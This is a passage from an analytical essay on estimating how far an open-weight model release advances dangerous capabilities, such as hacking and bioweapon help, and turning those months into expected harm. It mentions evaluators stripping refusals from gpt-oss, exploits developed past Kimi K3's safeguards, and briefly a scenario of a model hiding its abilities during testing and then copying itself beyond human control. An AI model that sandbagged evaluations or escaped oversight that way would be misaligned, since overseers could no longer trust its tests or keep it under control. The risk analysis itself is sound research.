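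A developer's past releases are weaker evidence of what it will release than an announcement is. Alibaba published the weights of the Qwen3 model in the table, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through the company's API. An assessor who assumed in 2025 that Alibaba would publish the weights of every strong Qwen model would have been wrong within a year.

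Where there is no announcement, the assessor can ask experts, specifying the capability level and asking them to assume that the developer in question does not publish. Asking for the probability that someone else will have published by each of several dates helps, since a single best guess hides the chance of a long wait. It also helps to ask separately when a rival will be able to build such a model and whether that rival will publish the weights, because people who know a lot about training models may know little about a company's commercial plans.

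If the developer publishes, nobody can check these forecasts, because N stays hypothetical. But the same experts can also forecast observable events, such as when the next open model will pass a given score. How accurate those forecasts prove is a reason to trust the experts more or less about N.

### How GPT-3's capabilities spread

A long time can pass between one developer building a model and another sharing the weights of an equally good one. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, found that it took 23 months for another developer to share the weights of a model as good, Meta's OPT-175B, and researchers had to apply for access. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 had weights that anyone could download immediately.

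Rivals could build models like GPT-3 well before Meta's release. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that came before Meta's, but none of their developers made the weights widely accessible. An assessor who based N on the date when a rival could first match GPT-3 would have been well over a year too early.

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90% confidence interval ran from 1 to 18 months. Public weights would have come later than that discovery. Cottier had spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, so an assessor with a few days should probably not claim a much narrower range.

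GPT-3's 23-month wait is a poor guide to the typical wait today. Computing cost was the main obstacle in 2020, and few organisations were trying to publish models of that size. In a companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier expected later models to spread differently. Several developers now publish strong models regularly, and the recent waits in the table are two to four months. GPT-3 is better evidence of what happens when most developers who can build a model choose not to publish it.

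### Independent rediscovery of software flaws

A similar question arises when a government finds a flaw in widely used software and decides whether to report it or keep it secret for its own use. The case for secrecy depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in a private stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that 15 to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

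If those rates stayed constant, half of the flaws would have been found a second time after about 12 years at RAND's rate and three to four years at the higher ones. The rates differ so much at least partly because secret stockpiles and flaws reported to software makers are different samples.

Neither rate applies directly to AI models. Two people looking for flaws in a large program may never find the same one, while AI developers are all trying to build more capable general models and watch each other's results. But the method of these studies is worth copying. They started with a set of discoveries, including the many that had no second discoverer, and counted how many had one within a given time. An average of only the gaps that have closed would leave out the longest waits.

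### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 41 days later, on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* in The Indian Express.

UK AISI and CAISI compared the two models in July. The table adds averages for the leading American closed models. Their ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

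| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, lets an attacker take control of the target. Neither open model achieved it, but K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the other two measures.

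If Z.ai had not published GLM-5.2, an open model at least as good at hacking would still have been available about six weeks later. GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four to seven months. Using that lag as the number of months advanced would overstate the effect of the release three- to fivefold.

The six weeks apply only to capability levels that GLM-5.2 reached and earlier open models had not. Its release did not make any other level available sooner. That includes the previous section's example, taking over the whole simulated network in half of all attempts, which GLM-5.2 could not do.

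An assessor must also check whether any other open model arrived in between. Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July. If Inkling had matched GLM-5.2, the advance would have been 29 days instead of 41. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling solved 64% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 83% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark doesn't test hacking, but the gap in scores makes Inkling an unlikely substitute for GLM-5.2 in long technical attacks.

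The estimate also depends on who might misuse the model. K3 was available as a hosted service from 16 July, and its safeguards did not stop UK AISI and CAISI from using it to develop exploits. The advance was therefore closer to 30 days for someone willing to risk Moonshot monitoring or banning them, but it may have been longer than 41 days for someone who insists on using their own hardware. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* put K3's weights at roughly 1.4 terabytes and predicted that cloud providers and larger companies would be the first to offer it at scale. A person whose server can run GLM-5.2 but not K3 would have had to wait for a smaller model.

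The six-week estimate also relies on hindsight, because Moonshot had not yet launched K3 when Z.ai published GLM-5.2. A forecast based on the average wait between open records would have been 82 days, twice the actual figure. Moonshot's release schedule was a better guide. It had released Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 at intervals of 82 and 83 days, and another 83 days would have put its next model on 12 July, 26 days after GLM-5.2. But a forecaster would also have had to guess that this model would be better at hacking than GLM-5.2. A reasonable estimate in June might have been one to three months.

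### When the advance is zero

Sometimes no forecast is needed, because people can already download a comparable model and the months advanced are zero. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI came close to this conclusion for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible at biology and hacking, simulating an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

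The specially trained version did slightly better than that. It beat the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. But Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because they did not give the other models the same training, and an attacker who could retrain gpt-oss could also retrain R1.

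On hacking, gpt-oss was compared only with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was weaker. This comparison doesn't help estimate N, because o3's weights were not public. The reassurance about hacking comes from gpt-oss's low absolute ability. It failed every simulated network without hints, so its release could bring forward little dangerous capability.

After internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and an attempt to train the model for harmful tasks, Thinking Machines similarly concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This is consistent with the fact that GLM-5.2 had been out for 29 days and scored higher on most of the coding and reasoning tests in Inkling's model card.

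However, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or to be easily customised, made harmful capabilities easier to use. Hardware requirements also affect ease of use. A compressed version of Inkling runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. A model with no new capabilities may still be the first that a particular group can run, in which case its release gives that group those capabilities earlier.

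The conclusion also depends on whether the existing open model really has the capability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and that the next open model with it would take three months to arrive (both figures are invented). The expected advance is then 0.3 months, or about nine days, which is small but matters if a month of availability could be very harmful.

### The chance of a very long wait

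The most likely wait can be a bad guide to the expected one. Suppose an assessor thinks a rival will probably publish a comparable model in two months, but sees a 5% chance that nobody else would do so for 60 months. These numbers are invented. The expected advance is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 4.9 months.

The unlikely long wait contributes 3 of the 4.9 months. Each percentage point of probability adds 0.58 months, so the expected advance is 2.6 months if the chance of a long wait is 1%, and 7.8 months if it is 10%. An assessor who reported only the most likely figure would report two months at any of these probabilities.

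The record of past releases can't show whether the chance of a gap lasting for years is 1% or 10%. Lambert's timeline has 17 gaps between key releases, none longer than six months. But even if each gap had a 16% chance of lasting for years, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 17 would.

A long wait could occur if developers decide that publishing is no longer worthwhile, as most of those that could match GPT-3 seem to have decided in 2020 and 2021, or if governments restrict open weights. Digital Trends reported that about 50 companies had backed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on open weights, which suggests that the companies took the possibility seriously.

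Such causes would affect several rivals at once, which the earlier calculation leaves out because it treats the three rivals as independent. It gives only about a 2% chance that nobody publishes within six months, and almost no chance that nobody does within five years. If a new law stopped all three, publication would be no more likely than with one rival. An assessor who multiplies separate probabilities should account separately for the chance of a common cause.

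It's best to report the likely wait and the chance of a long one separately, because an expected value of 4.9 months can hide two disagreements. People may well agree that a rival will probably publish in two months but disagree about the 5% chance of a five-year wait. They may also disagree about how harmful the later months of that wait would be.

### When rivals depend on the release

So far, we have used the next comparable release to estimate N. That works only if the rival would have published on the same date without the release being assessed, and often that release helps the rival. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Someone assessing K2.5 should therefore not treat Inkling's release date as independent evidence of N, because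 Inkling might have arrived later or been weaker without K2.5.

Developers often publish more than weights, and the extra material can help rivals too. With K3, Moonshot AI released a technical report and some of its training software, including a library that speeds up communication between chips and a system for running the environments in which AI agents train. In its announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, the company said it hoped these tools would help others train their next models.

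In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that EleutherAI, which builds open models, shortened its project by one month by copying training settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. He thought the lack of open training code had delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. These rough figures from 2022 suggest that published settings and code save weeks or a few months, which is as long as many of the waits an assessor is trying to estimate.

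If the release saved the rival *h* months, N is the rival's actual release date plus *h*. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model in January and a rival follows in April, having saved four months by training on the first model's outputs. Without the January release, the rival would have published in August, so the release brought the capability forward by seven months, even though the two releases were three months apart.

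A release can also delay rivals' releases. A company with a similar model may decide not to publish it once a good open model exists, since it would attract little attention. The next comparable release then comes later than N, and the observed gap is longer than the actual advance. An assessor can usually do no more than ask what each likely rival took from the release and whether the rival changed its plans.

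GLM-5.2 may have influenced when Moonshot launched K3, but it probably had little effect on what K3 could do. Moonshot launched K3 only 30 days after GLM-5.2, which left little time for GLM-5.2 to contribute to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

N may also depend on closed models. American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and Digital Trends reported in July that Moonshot had not publicly responded. The Decoder suggests such training could explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than its general scores would imply. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so there would have been little hacking material to copy. If this speculation is right, open models may take longer to match closed ones at hacking than at ordinary programming, and N would depend partly on how well closed developers' safeguards hold.

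Dependence is hardest to handle when several developers each justify a release by pointing to the others. Suppose A is ready to publish in January and B in February, and nobody else would have a comparable model until December. A can correctly claim to advance the capability by only one month, because B is about to publish, and B can correctly claim to advance it by nothing, because A already has. Yet if both had held back, the capability would have become widely available eleven months later. One month is the right estimate for A if it can't influence B, but a government considering a rule that would bind both should use eleven.

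## Turning months into expected harm

The number of months advanced does not by itself measure harm. An extra year of a capability that helps people write spam may do less damage than an extra week of one that helps them shut down a power grid. To estimate the harm, an assessor also needs the risk per month, and has to judge whether that risk would rise or fall during the period and whether the release itself would change it.

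### Adding up the months

Compare two histories, one with the release and one without it. Before R, the capability is not widely available in either, so both contain the same harm. Between R and N, only the history with the release has the capability widely available, and it contains extra harm as a result. From N onwards, both have it. If the two histories are the same from then on, they contain the same harm again. A release that meets this last condition is a pure time shift, and the harm it adds is the monthly risk summed from R to N:

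added harm = ∫ r(t) dt, from t = R to t = N,

where r(t) is the monthly risk at date t. This derivation is original, as are the others below that have no named source. The amounts of harm and the dates in the examples are invented.

Suppose a release brings a capability forward by four months, and the monthly risk when the weights come out is 1,000 units of harm, where a unit could be a death or a million dollars of damage. The added harm depends on how the risk changes over those four months.

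| Monthly risk | Level after four months | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Halves every 12 months | 794 | About 3,570 |
| Halves every 3 months | 397 | About 2,610 |

The risk might halve because software companies fix flaws or because suppliers of synthetic DNA screen more of their orders. If it halves every *h* months from a starting level of r₀, and the release advances the capability by *m* months, then

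added harm = r₀ × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−m/h)).

Multiplying the starting risk by four months would overstate the harm by 12% if the risk halves every year, and by 53% if it halves every three months. For a short advance, this error is probably small compared with the uncertainty about the starting risk, but for a long advance it can be very large. If the risk halves every three months, the added harm can never exceed about 4,330 units, however long the advance, whereas a constant risk would add 24,000 units over two years.

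A small chance of a very long wait adds less expected harm if the risk declines over time. In the earlier example, there was a 95% chance that a rival would publish in two months and a 5% chance that nobody would for 60 months, so the expected advance was 4.9 months. At a constant 1,000 units a month, the expected harm is 4,900 units, and the long wait accounts for about three-fifths of it. If the risk halves every 12 months, the expected harm falls to about 2,630 units, and the long wait accounts for about a third. Putting the 4.9-month average straight into the formula for declining risk would give about 4,270 units, which is far too high. An assessor should therefore calculate the harm for each possible wait before averaging.

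Estimates of how fast defensive work reduces the risk are guesses, and the closest published ones concern loss of human control over AI, not misuse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) fits a model to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk, halving it about every eight months. At that rate, the four-month advance would add about 3,380 units of harm. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) guesses that a year of research would lower the risk from superintelligent AI from 50% to about 49%. At that rate, the risk would fall by less than 1% over four months, leaving the added harm close to 4,000 units. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

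The monthly risk can also rise, for example because falling prices let more people run the model. If that risk doubled every 12 months, the same advance would add about 4,500 units.

### What starts the defensive work

All of these versions assume that the release does not change when defences improve. Whether that is true depends on what prompts defenders to start working on them.

Suppose defenders need 18 months to end the danger, and the monthly risk stays at 1,000 units until they finish. A closed model first shows the capability in month 0. A developer releases an open model with that capability in month 2. Without the release, the capability would have become widely available in month 6, four months later.

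| What starts the work | Exposure without the release | Exposure with the release | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed model appears | 12 months (6 to 18) | 16 months (2 to 18) | 4,000 |
| The capability becomes widely available | 18 months (6 to 24) | 18 months (2 to 20) | 0 |

If defenders start when the closed model appears, they finish in month 18 whatever the open developer does, so publishing earlier exposes people for four more months.

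If defenders wait until the capability is widely available, earlier publication also makes them start earlier. Harm then begins in month 2 instead of month 6, but the danger ends in month 20 instead of month 24, so the total harm is the same and comes earlier. Summing the monthly risk from R to N would still give 4,000 units, because that sum includes the early harm but leaves out the harm avoided after month 20. Strictly speaking, this release is not a pure time shift, because by month 6 defenders have already worked for four months, while without the release they would only be starting.

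Some people would still rather have the harm later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 3% a year as a medium discount rate. At that rate, 18,000 units of harm count for about 1% more, or at most 180 units, when they come four months sooner. This is far less than the 4,000 units that the release adds if defenders start early.

The saving at the end also depends on defenders eventually ending the danger. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood its consequences. If defenders never end the danger, starting earlier saves nothing, and the release adds four months of harm.

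Real defenders probably do some work before wide availability and more after it. Let *a* be the pace of the early work as a share of the later pace. If *a* is one half, defenders complete three months' worth of work by month 6, which leaves 15 months of exposure. If the capability is already widely available in month 2, they have completed only one month's worth and 17 months remain. The release therefore adds two months of exposure. As long as defenders would not have finished before N,

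added exposure = a × (N − R).

The assessor can also split the monthly risk between groups of targets. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 units come from attacks on organisations whose defenders start when the closed model appears, and 300 from attacks on organisations that wait until the capability is widely available. A four-month advance adds 2,800 units, all from the organisations that start early. A society that prepares early loses more from an early release than one that doesn't prepare early, but its total exposure is still lower. In the table, people have 16 months of exposure with early preparation and an early release, and 18 months without early preparation.

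Some defensive work can't start before the capability exists. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives the example of developers who need six more months to design, install and test a safety mechanism for controlling an advanced AI after the rest of the system works. Something similar may apply to hacking. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models to find and fix flaws before people with weaker, widely available models can exploit them. Suppose this takes six months from the appearance of the closed model. Without the release, defenders finish in month 6, just as the capability becomes widely available, and nobody is exposed. With the release, people are exposed for four months before defenders finish, so all of the danger in this example comes from the release.

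Other defensive work can start long before the closed model appears. Bernardi and colleagues report that the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread. When Toner wrote her essay, she thought forecasts were already clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices make known pathogens. If defenders start an 18-month task 14 months before the closed model appears, they finish in month 4, and an open release in month 2 adds two months of exposure rather than four. If they start 16 months before, they finish in month 2 and the release adds no exposure.

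Defensive work may start only after an incident, as Scott Alexander expects for criminal misuse. If the first serious attack came three months after wide availability, and the work then took 18 months, people would be exposed for 21 months with or without the earlier release. His view therefore implies that an earlier release mostly brings the harm forward rather than adding to it. But it also implies that people make little use of the adaptation buffer, which does not support the policy.

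To choose a value for *a*, an assessor can list the main defences against the threat and find out which ones someone is already funding and carrying out. Plans that depend on a future emergency shouldn't count as early work. The assessor should also ask whether defenders would start sooner if the capability spread sooner. A developer who argues that a release causes no added harm because it will prompt people to prepare assumes a low value of *a*, and should be able to say who would start work and when.

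### Risks that build up and risks that come once

A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Nick Bostrom appears to have originated this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. In his 2026 paper, he uses heart disease as a comparison. A patient who leaves it untreated has a small risk of dying each day, which adds up, while a patient who has surgery faces a larger risk all at once.

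Misuse often resembles a state risk. If criminals use an open model to run scams or ransomware, each additional month brings more victims. The longer the capability is available, the greater the chance that someone who has not yet considered a biological attack decides to attempt one. For risks like these, expected harm depends directly on the months advanced, and the sum from R to N is a good estimate unless the release also makes the danger end sooner.

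Other misuse is closer to a step risk. Suppose a new open model makes it easy to find one type of flaw in old software. Attackers exploit many of these flaws in the first weeks, and then the software's owners fix them. This burst of attacks happens once, whether the capability spreads in month 2 or month 6. Similarly, a group that has already decided to attack and lacks only the capability would attack in either case, but sooner if the capability spreads earlier.

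For a step risk, the added harm is not a monthly rate multiplied by the months advanced. If J(t) is the harm from the burst when the capability becomes widely available at date t, then

added harm = J(R) − J(N).

The release adds harm only if defenders would have used the extra months to strengthen their defences. Otherwise, the burst is the same size on both dates. Suppose the burst would cause 10,000 units of harm in month 0, and preparation halves this every 12 months. It would cause about 8,910 units in month 2 and 7,070 in month 6, so a four-month advance adds about 1,840. An assessor who treated the burst as 10,000 units of harm per month would estimate the added harm at more than 30,000 units.

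The harm from a step risk need not all come on one day, because the distinction is about what determines the total harm. When defenders start only at wide availability and need 18 months, the total is 18,000 units whenever wide availability comes. The release moves all of that harm to an earlier date, just as it would move a single burst. According to EA Forum's article, a step risk gives no general reason to postpone or hurry the transition. Any reason has to be specific, such as whether defenders would use the extra time.

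Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development may raise the risk of catastrophe in each period and still make it less likely that one ever happens, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. This might seem to favour early release. If an open release brought both the attacks and the defences forward by four months, the dangerous period would start and end earlier without getting longer.

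However, their argument is about an acceleration that does not favour one sector over another. An open release may help attackers more than defenders, because many large companies could already use a closed model for defence while attackers could not. In that case the dangerous period starts earlier but ends at about the same time. The argument fits better where defenders also lacked access, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on their systems.

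### Attackers need time to learn

People rarely do the most damage they can with a model on the day it comes out. They may first have to train away its safeguards, set up hardware, build tools around it and find out which targets it can handle. Bostrom similarly points out in his paper on openness that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort even when anyone is free to use it.

Learning time delays the added harm. Suppose attackers need six months of practice before they can do anything harmful, after which the monthly risk is a constant 1,000 units. Harm then starts in month 8 if the capability becomes widely available in month 2, or in month 12 if it becomes widely available in month 6. The release still adds 4,000 units, but all of them fall between months 8 and 12, after N. Anyone who counted harm only between R and N would find none and might wrongly conclude that the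 release had been harmless.

If attackers' skills improve gradually, the added harm is spread over a longer period. If the monthly risk instead rises steadily from zero to 1,000 over the first six months and then stays there, the release adds about 1,330 units before N and 2,670 after it, again 4,000 in total. Most of the added harm comes after N because attackers in the history with the release have had four more months of practice, and this advantage lasts until attackers in the other history catch up.

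So if attackers need *k* months to learn in either history, the assessor should instead sum the monthly risk from R + k to N + k. This does not change the total if the monthly risk is constant, but it reduces the total if defenders are improving, because attackers face better defences by the time they are ready. The table assumes that the risk from fully practised attackers would be 1,000 units a month at the release and would fall on a schedule that the release does not affect.

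| Risk from practised attackers | Added harm with no learning time | Added harm with six months of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Halves every 12 months | About 3,570 | About 2,530 |
| Halves every 3 months | About 2,610 | About 650 |

If defenders would finish their work before attackers are ready, the release adds no expected harm. This is a reason to estimate attackers' learning time and defence time together, since a six-month learning period helps little if defenders make no progress during it.

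Attackers may start learning before R, by practising on weaker open models or on a closed model before its developer bans them. Someone who has built tools around one open model can probably switch to a better one quickly. For them, *k* may be days or weeks, and the added harm starts almost at once. They have more to learn when an open model is the first to make a new kind of attack possible.

A delay that affects only the release under assessment shortens the advance, whereas learning time that applies equally to both models only postpones it. For example, if people need months to obtain enough hardware for a very large model but could run the rival's later model immediately, the release gives them less of a head start.

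### When simple multiplication fails

Expected amounts of harm can be added across months without limit. If criminals carry out five extra ransomware attacks a month, four additional months bring 20 attacks. But some of the worst misuse risks are better described as the chance of a single catastrophe, and adding monthly probabilities gives the wrong answer when the total is large. A 25% chance each month would add up to 150% over six months.

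The standard solution is to use a hazard rate, which is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe strikes as long as it has not already struck. Adding the rate over all the months of exposure gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during that time is

1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, the hazard stays at 0.01 a month for twelve months. That gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%, so multiplying the hazard by the number of months gives nearly the right probability. In Gan's scenario for the development of very advanced AI, however, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month. This can't be a probability, because it is greater than one, but it corresponds to about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month.

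The assessor of an open release has to include the danger that would have followed N anyway. In the case where defenders start when the closed model appears, people are exposed for 12 months without the release and 16 months with it. Suppose the hazard of a single catastrophe is 0.05 a month throughout.

| | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 0.60 | 45.1% |
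| With the release | 0.80 | 55.1% |

The release adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe. Multiplying the 5% monthly risk by the four months advanced would give 20 points, twice as much. The probability of a catastrophe between R and N is 18%, but this also overstates the added risk, because in many of the cases where a catastrophe happens in those four months, one would have happened later even without the release.

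If H₀ is the cumulative hazard without the release and ΔH is the amount the release adds, the added probability is

e^(−H₀) × (1 − e^(−ΔH)).

The first factor is the chance of getting through the later period safely without the release. When that chance is small, an earlier release can't add much to the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, although it can bring one forward. The assessor multiplies the added probability by the damage to find the added expected harm. If the catastrophe would cause 100,000 units of harm, the release adds about 9,950 units of expected harm, compared with 20,000 from simple multiplication.

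At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the same release adds 3.5 percentage points and simple multiplication gives 4, a difference too small to matter in most assessments. Multiplication is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the probability of catastrophe is low over the whole period of exposure, including the months after N, and not just between R and N.

When defensive work starts also matters for a single catastrophe. If defenders begin only at wide availability, people are exposed for 18 months with or without the release, so the cumulative hazard is 0.90 and the probability of catastrophe is about 59% in both cases. The release only moves the expected date of the catastrophe four months earlier.

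## Putting a figure on the risk in one month

The examples so far use an invented monthly risk of 1,000 units. A real figure is harder to find than the number of months advanced, because the worst outcomes have never happened and estimates of them rest largely on judgement. Most published estimates are for a whole year, so an assessor has to convert them to monthly figures.

### From a year to a month

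To get a monthly figure for expected deaths or financial losses, the assessor can divide the annual figure by twelve. For an annual probability *p*, the exact monthly equivalent is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/12), but dividing by twelve is close enough when *p* is small. An annual chance of 1.5% is 0.126% a month by the exact formula and 0.125% by division. At an annual chance of 50%, the two methods give 5.6% and 4.2%.

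Choosing the wrong baseline causes much larger errors. Monthly risk is the extra harm from wide availability, so the assessor should convert to a monthly figure only the difference in annual risk between a world with the capability and a world without it. If the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.3% without the capability and 1.5% with it, wide availability adds 1.2 percentage points a year, or 0.1 points a month. Converting the full 1.5% would wrongly attribute the existing 0.3% to the release.

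An annual estimate may also include early months when attackers are still learning to use the model. This learning period mostly delays the added harm, so the assessor should use the rate for practised attackers.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

The earlier figure of about 100,000 deaths a year, or about 8,300 a month, comes closest to the right comparison for open weights. It compares dangerous open models with well-guarded closed ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the estimate in 2025 for open models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons.

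Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But a rise of 0.1 percentage points gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, or 2,500 a month. Reaching 100,000 a year would take a rise of about 0.33 points, more than three times as large.

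Greenblatt may have had worse pandemics in mind, since he notes that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed and that one attack could inspire others. At 0.1 percentage points a year, an average toll of 100 million would give 100,000 expected deaths. He doesn't show this calculation, however, so an assessor who uses his headline figure should say which assumption accounts for the difference.

Greenblatt also compares the deaths with the economic benefits of open weights. He values each of the 100,000 deaths a year at $1 million to $10 million, for an annual cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To outweigh that, open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models as closed services, and he doubts that they would. With 30,000 deaths, the required gain falls to between 0.03% and 0.3%, which is easier to believe. He still thinks such releases are probably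 beneficial overall, because of their effect on later risks from AI.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought 0.1% was too low and asked where it came from. Another suggested it was too high, pointing out that attacks meant to kill as many people as possible are rare even though terrorists already have many cheap ways to carry them out. The security expert Bruce Schneier showed the range of options by collecting ideas for attacks in a contest. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify his low probability, and that media coverage of an early incident could produce imitators.

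A third commenter worried more about a dangerous model that hides its abilities during testing, gets released and then copies itself without human control. Greenblatt's figure leaves out deaths from that scenario.

### How many people would try

The argument about would-be terrorists is easier to assess when the estimate is split into factors. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes such an estimate for "lone wolf" attacks, meaning attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would avoid being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplies by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and by the number of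 people such an epidemic would kill.

His main scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. It also assumes no new safeguards.

| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.05% |
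| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The difference is 12,000 deaths a year, or 1,000 a month. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, which puts the annual cost at about $100 billion. Greenblatt expects eight times as many deaths, but the bottom of Greenblatt's cost range is the same because it is based on only $1 million per death.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because much of the original risk comes from people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti thinks they are more likely to try, and many of them can already make a virus, so AI helps them less.

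Righetti also varied the factors one at a time. If 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus but no more of them wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year but their skills did not improve, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000.

Righetti estimates that about 20 million such graduates have enough money to try, so a rate of one in a million would mean about 20 attempts a year. His central estimate is 0.03 per million, or less than one attempt a year, and he doubles it when AI makes success more likely. A toll like Greenblatt's is therefore plausible if many more people would try than Righetti expects. Readers who find 20 attempts a year hard to believe have reason to use a lower figure.

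The historical record does little to settle this. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving ricin, a poison, in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he interviewed thought that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Police may not publicise plots they stop, and terrorists' choice of weapon can change quickly after a widely reported attack.

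Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed Righetti's model. Their median estimates rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, an increase of 500 a month. These estimates support his model less than independent ones would, because the reviewers read a draft with his reasoning before giving their own numbers.

### What a larger group of experts forecast

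*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters, none of whom had seen Righetti's estimates. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of capability.

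The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about failed laboratory experiments. Spread over 12 months, that increase is 0.1 percentage points a month. To convert it into expected deaths, the assessor needs the average size of the epidemic, which this forecast doesn't provide.

| Assumed average deaths per epidemic | Added deaths a month |
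|---|---|
| 100,000, the survey's threshold | 100 |
| 2.5 million, Righetti's average | 2,500 |
| 30 million, Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19 | 30,000 |

Righetti's average covers epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, so it is probably somewhat low for this survey. The smallest figure in the table is a minimum, because it is calculated as if no epidemic goes beyond the threshold.

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, so it does not measure the effect of passing the test. Most respondents did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030. When asked to suppose it happened by early 2026, they may have pictured a world in which AI had also advanced surprisingly fast in many other ways. OpenAI's o3 had in fact matched a top team by April 2025, but this does not show that the annual risk has been 1.5% ever since.

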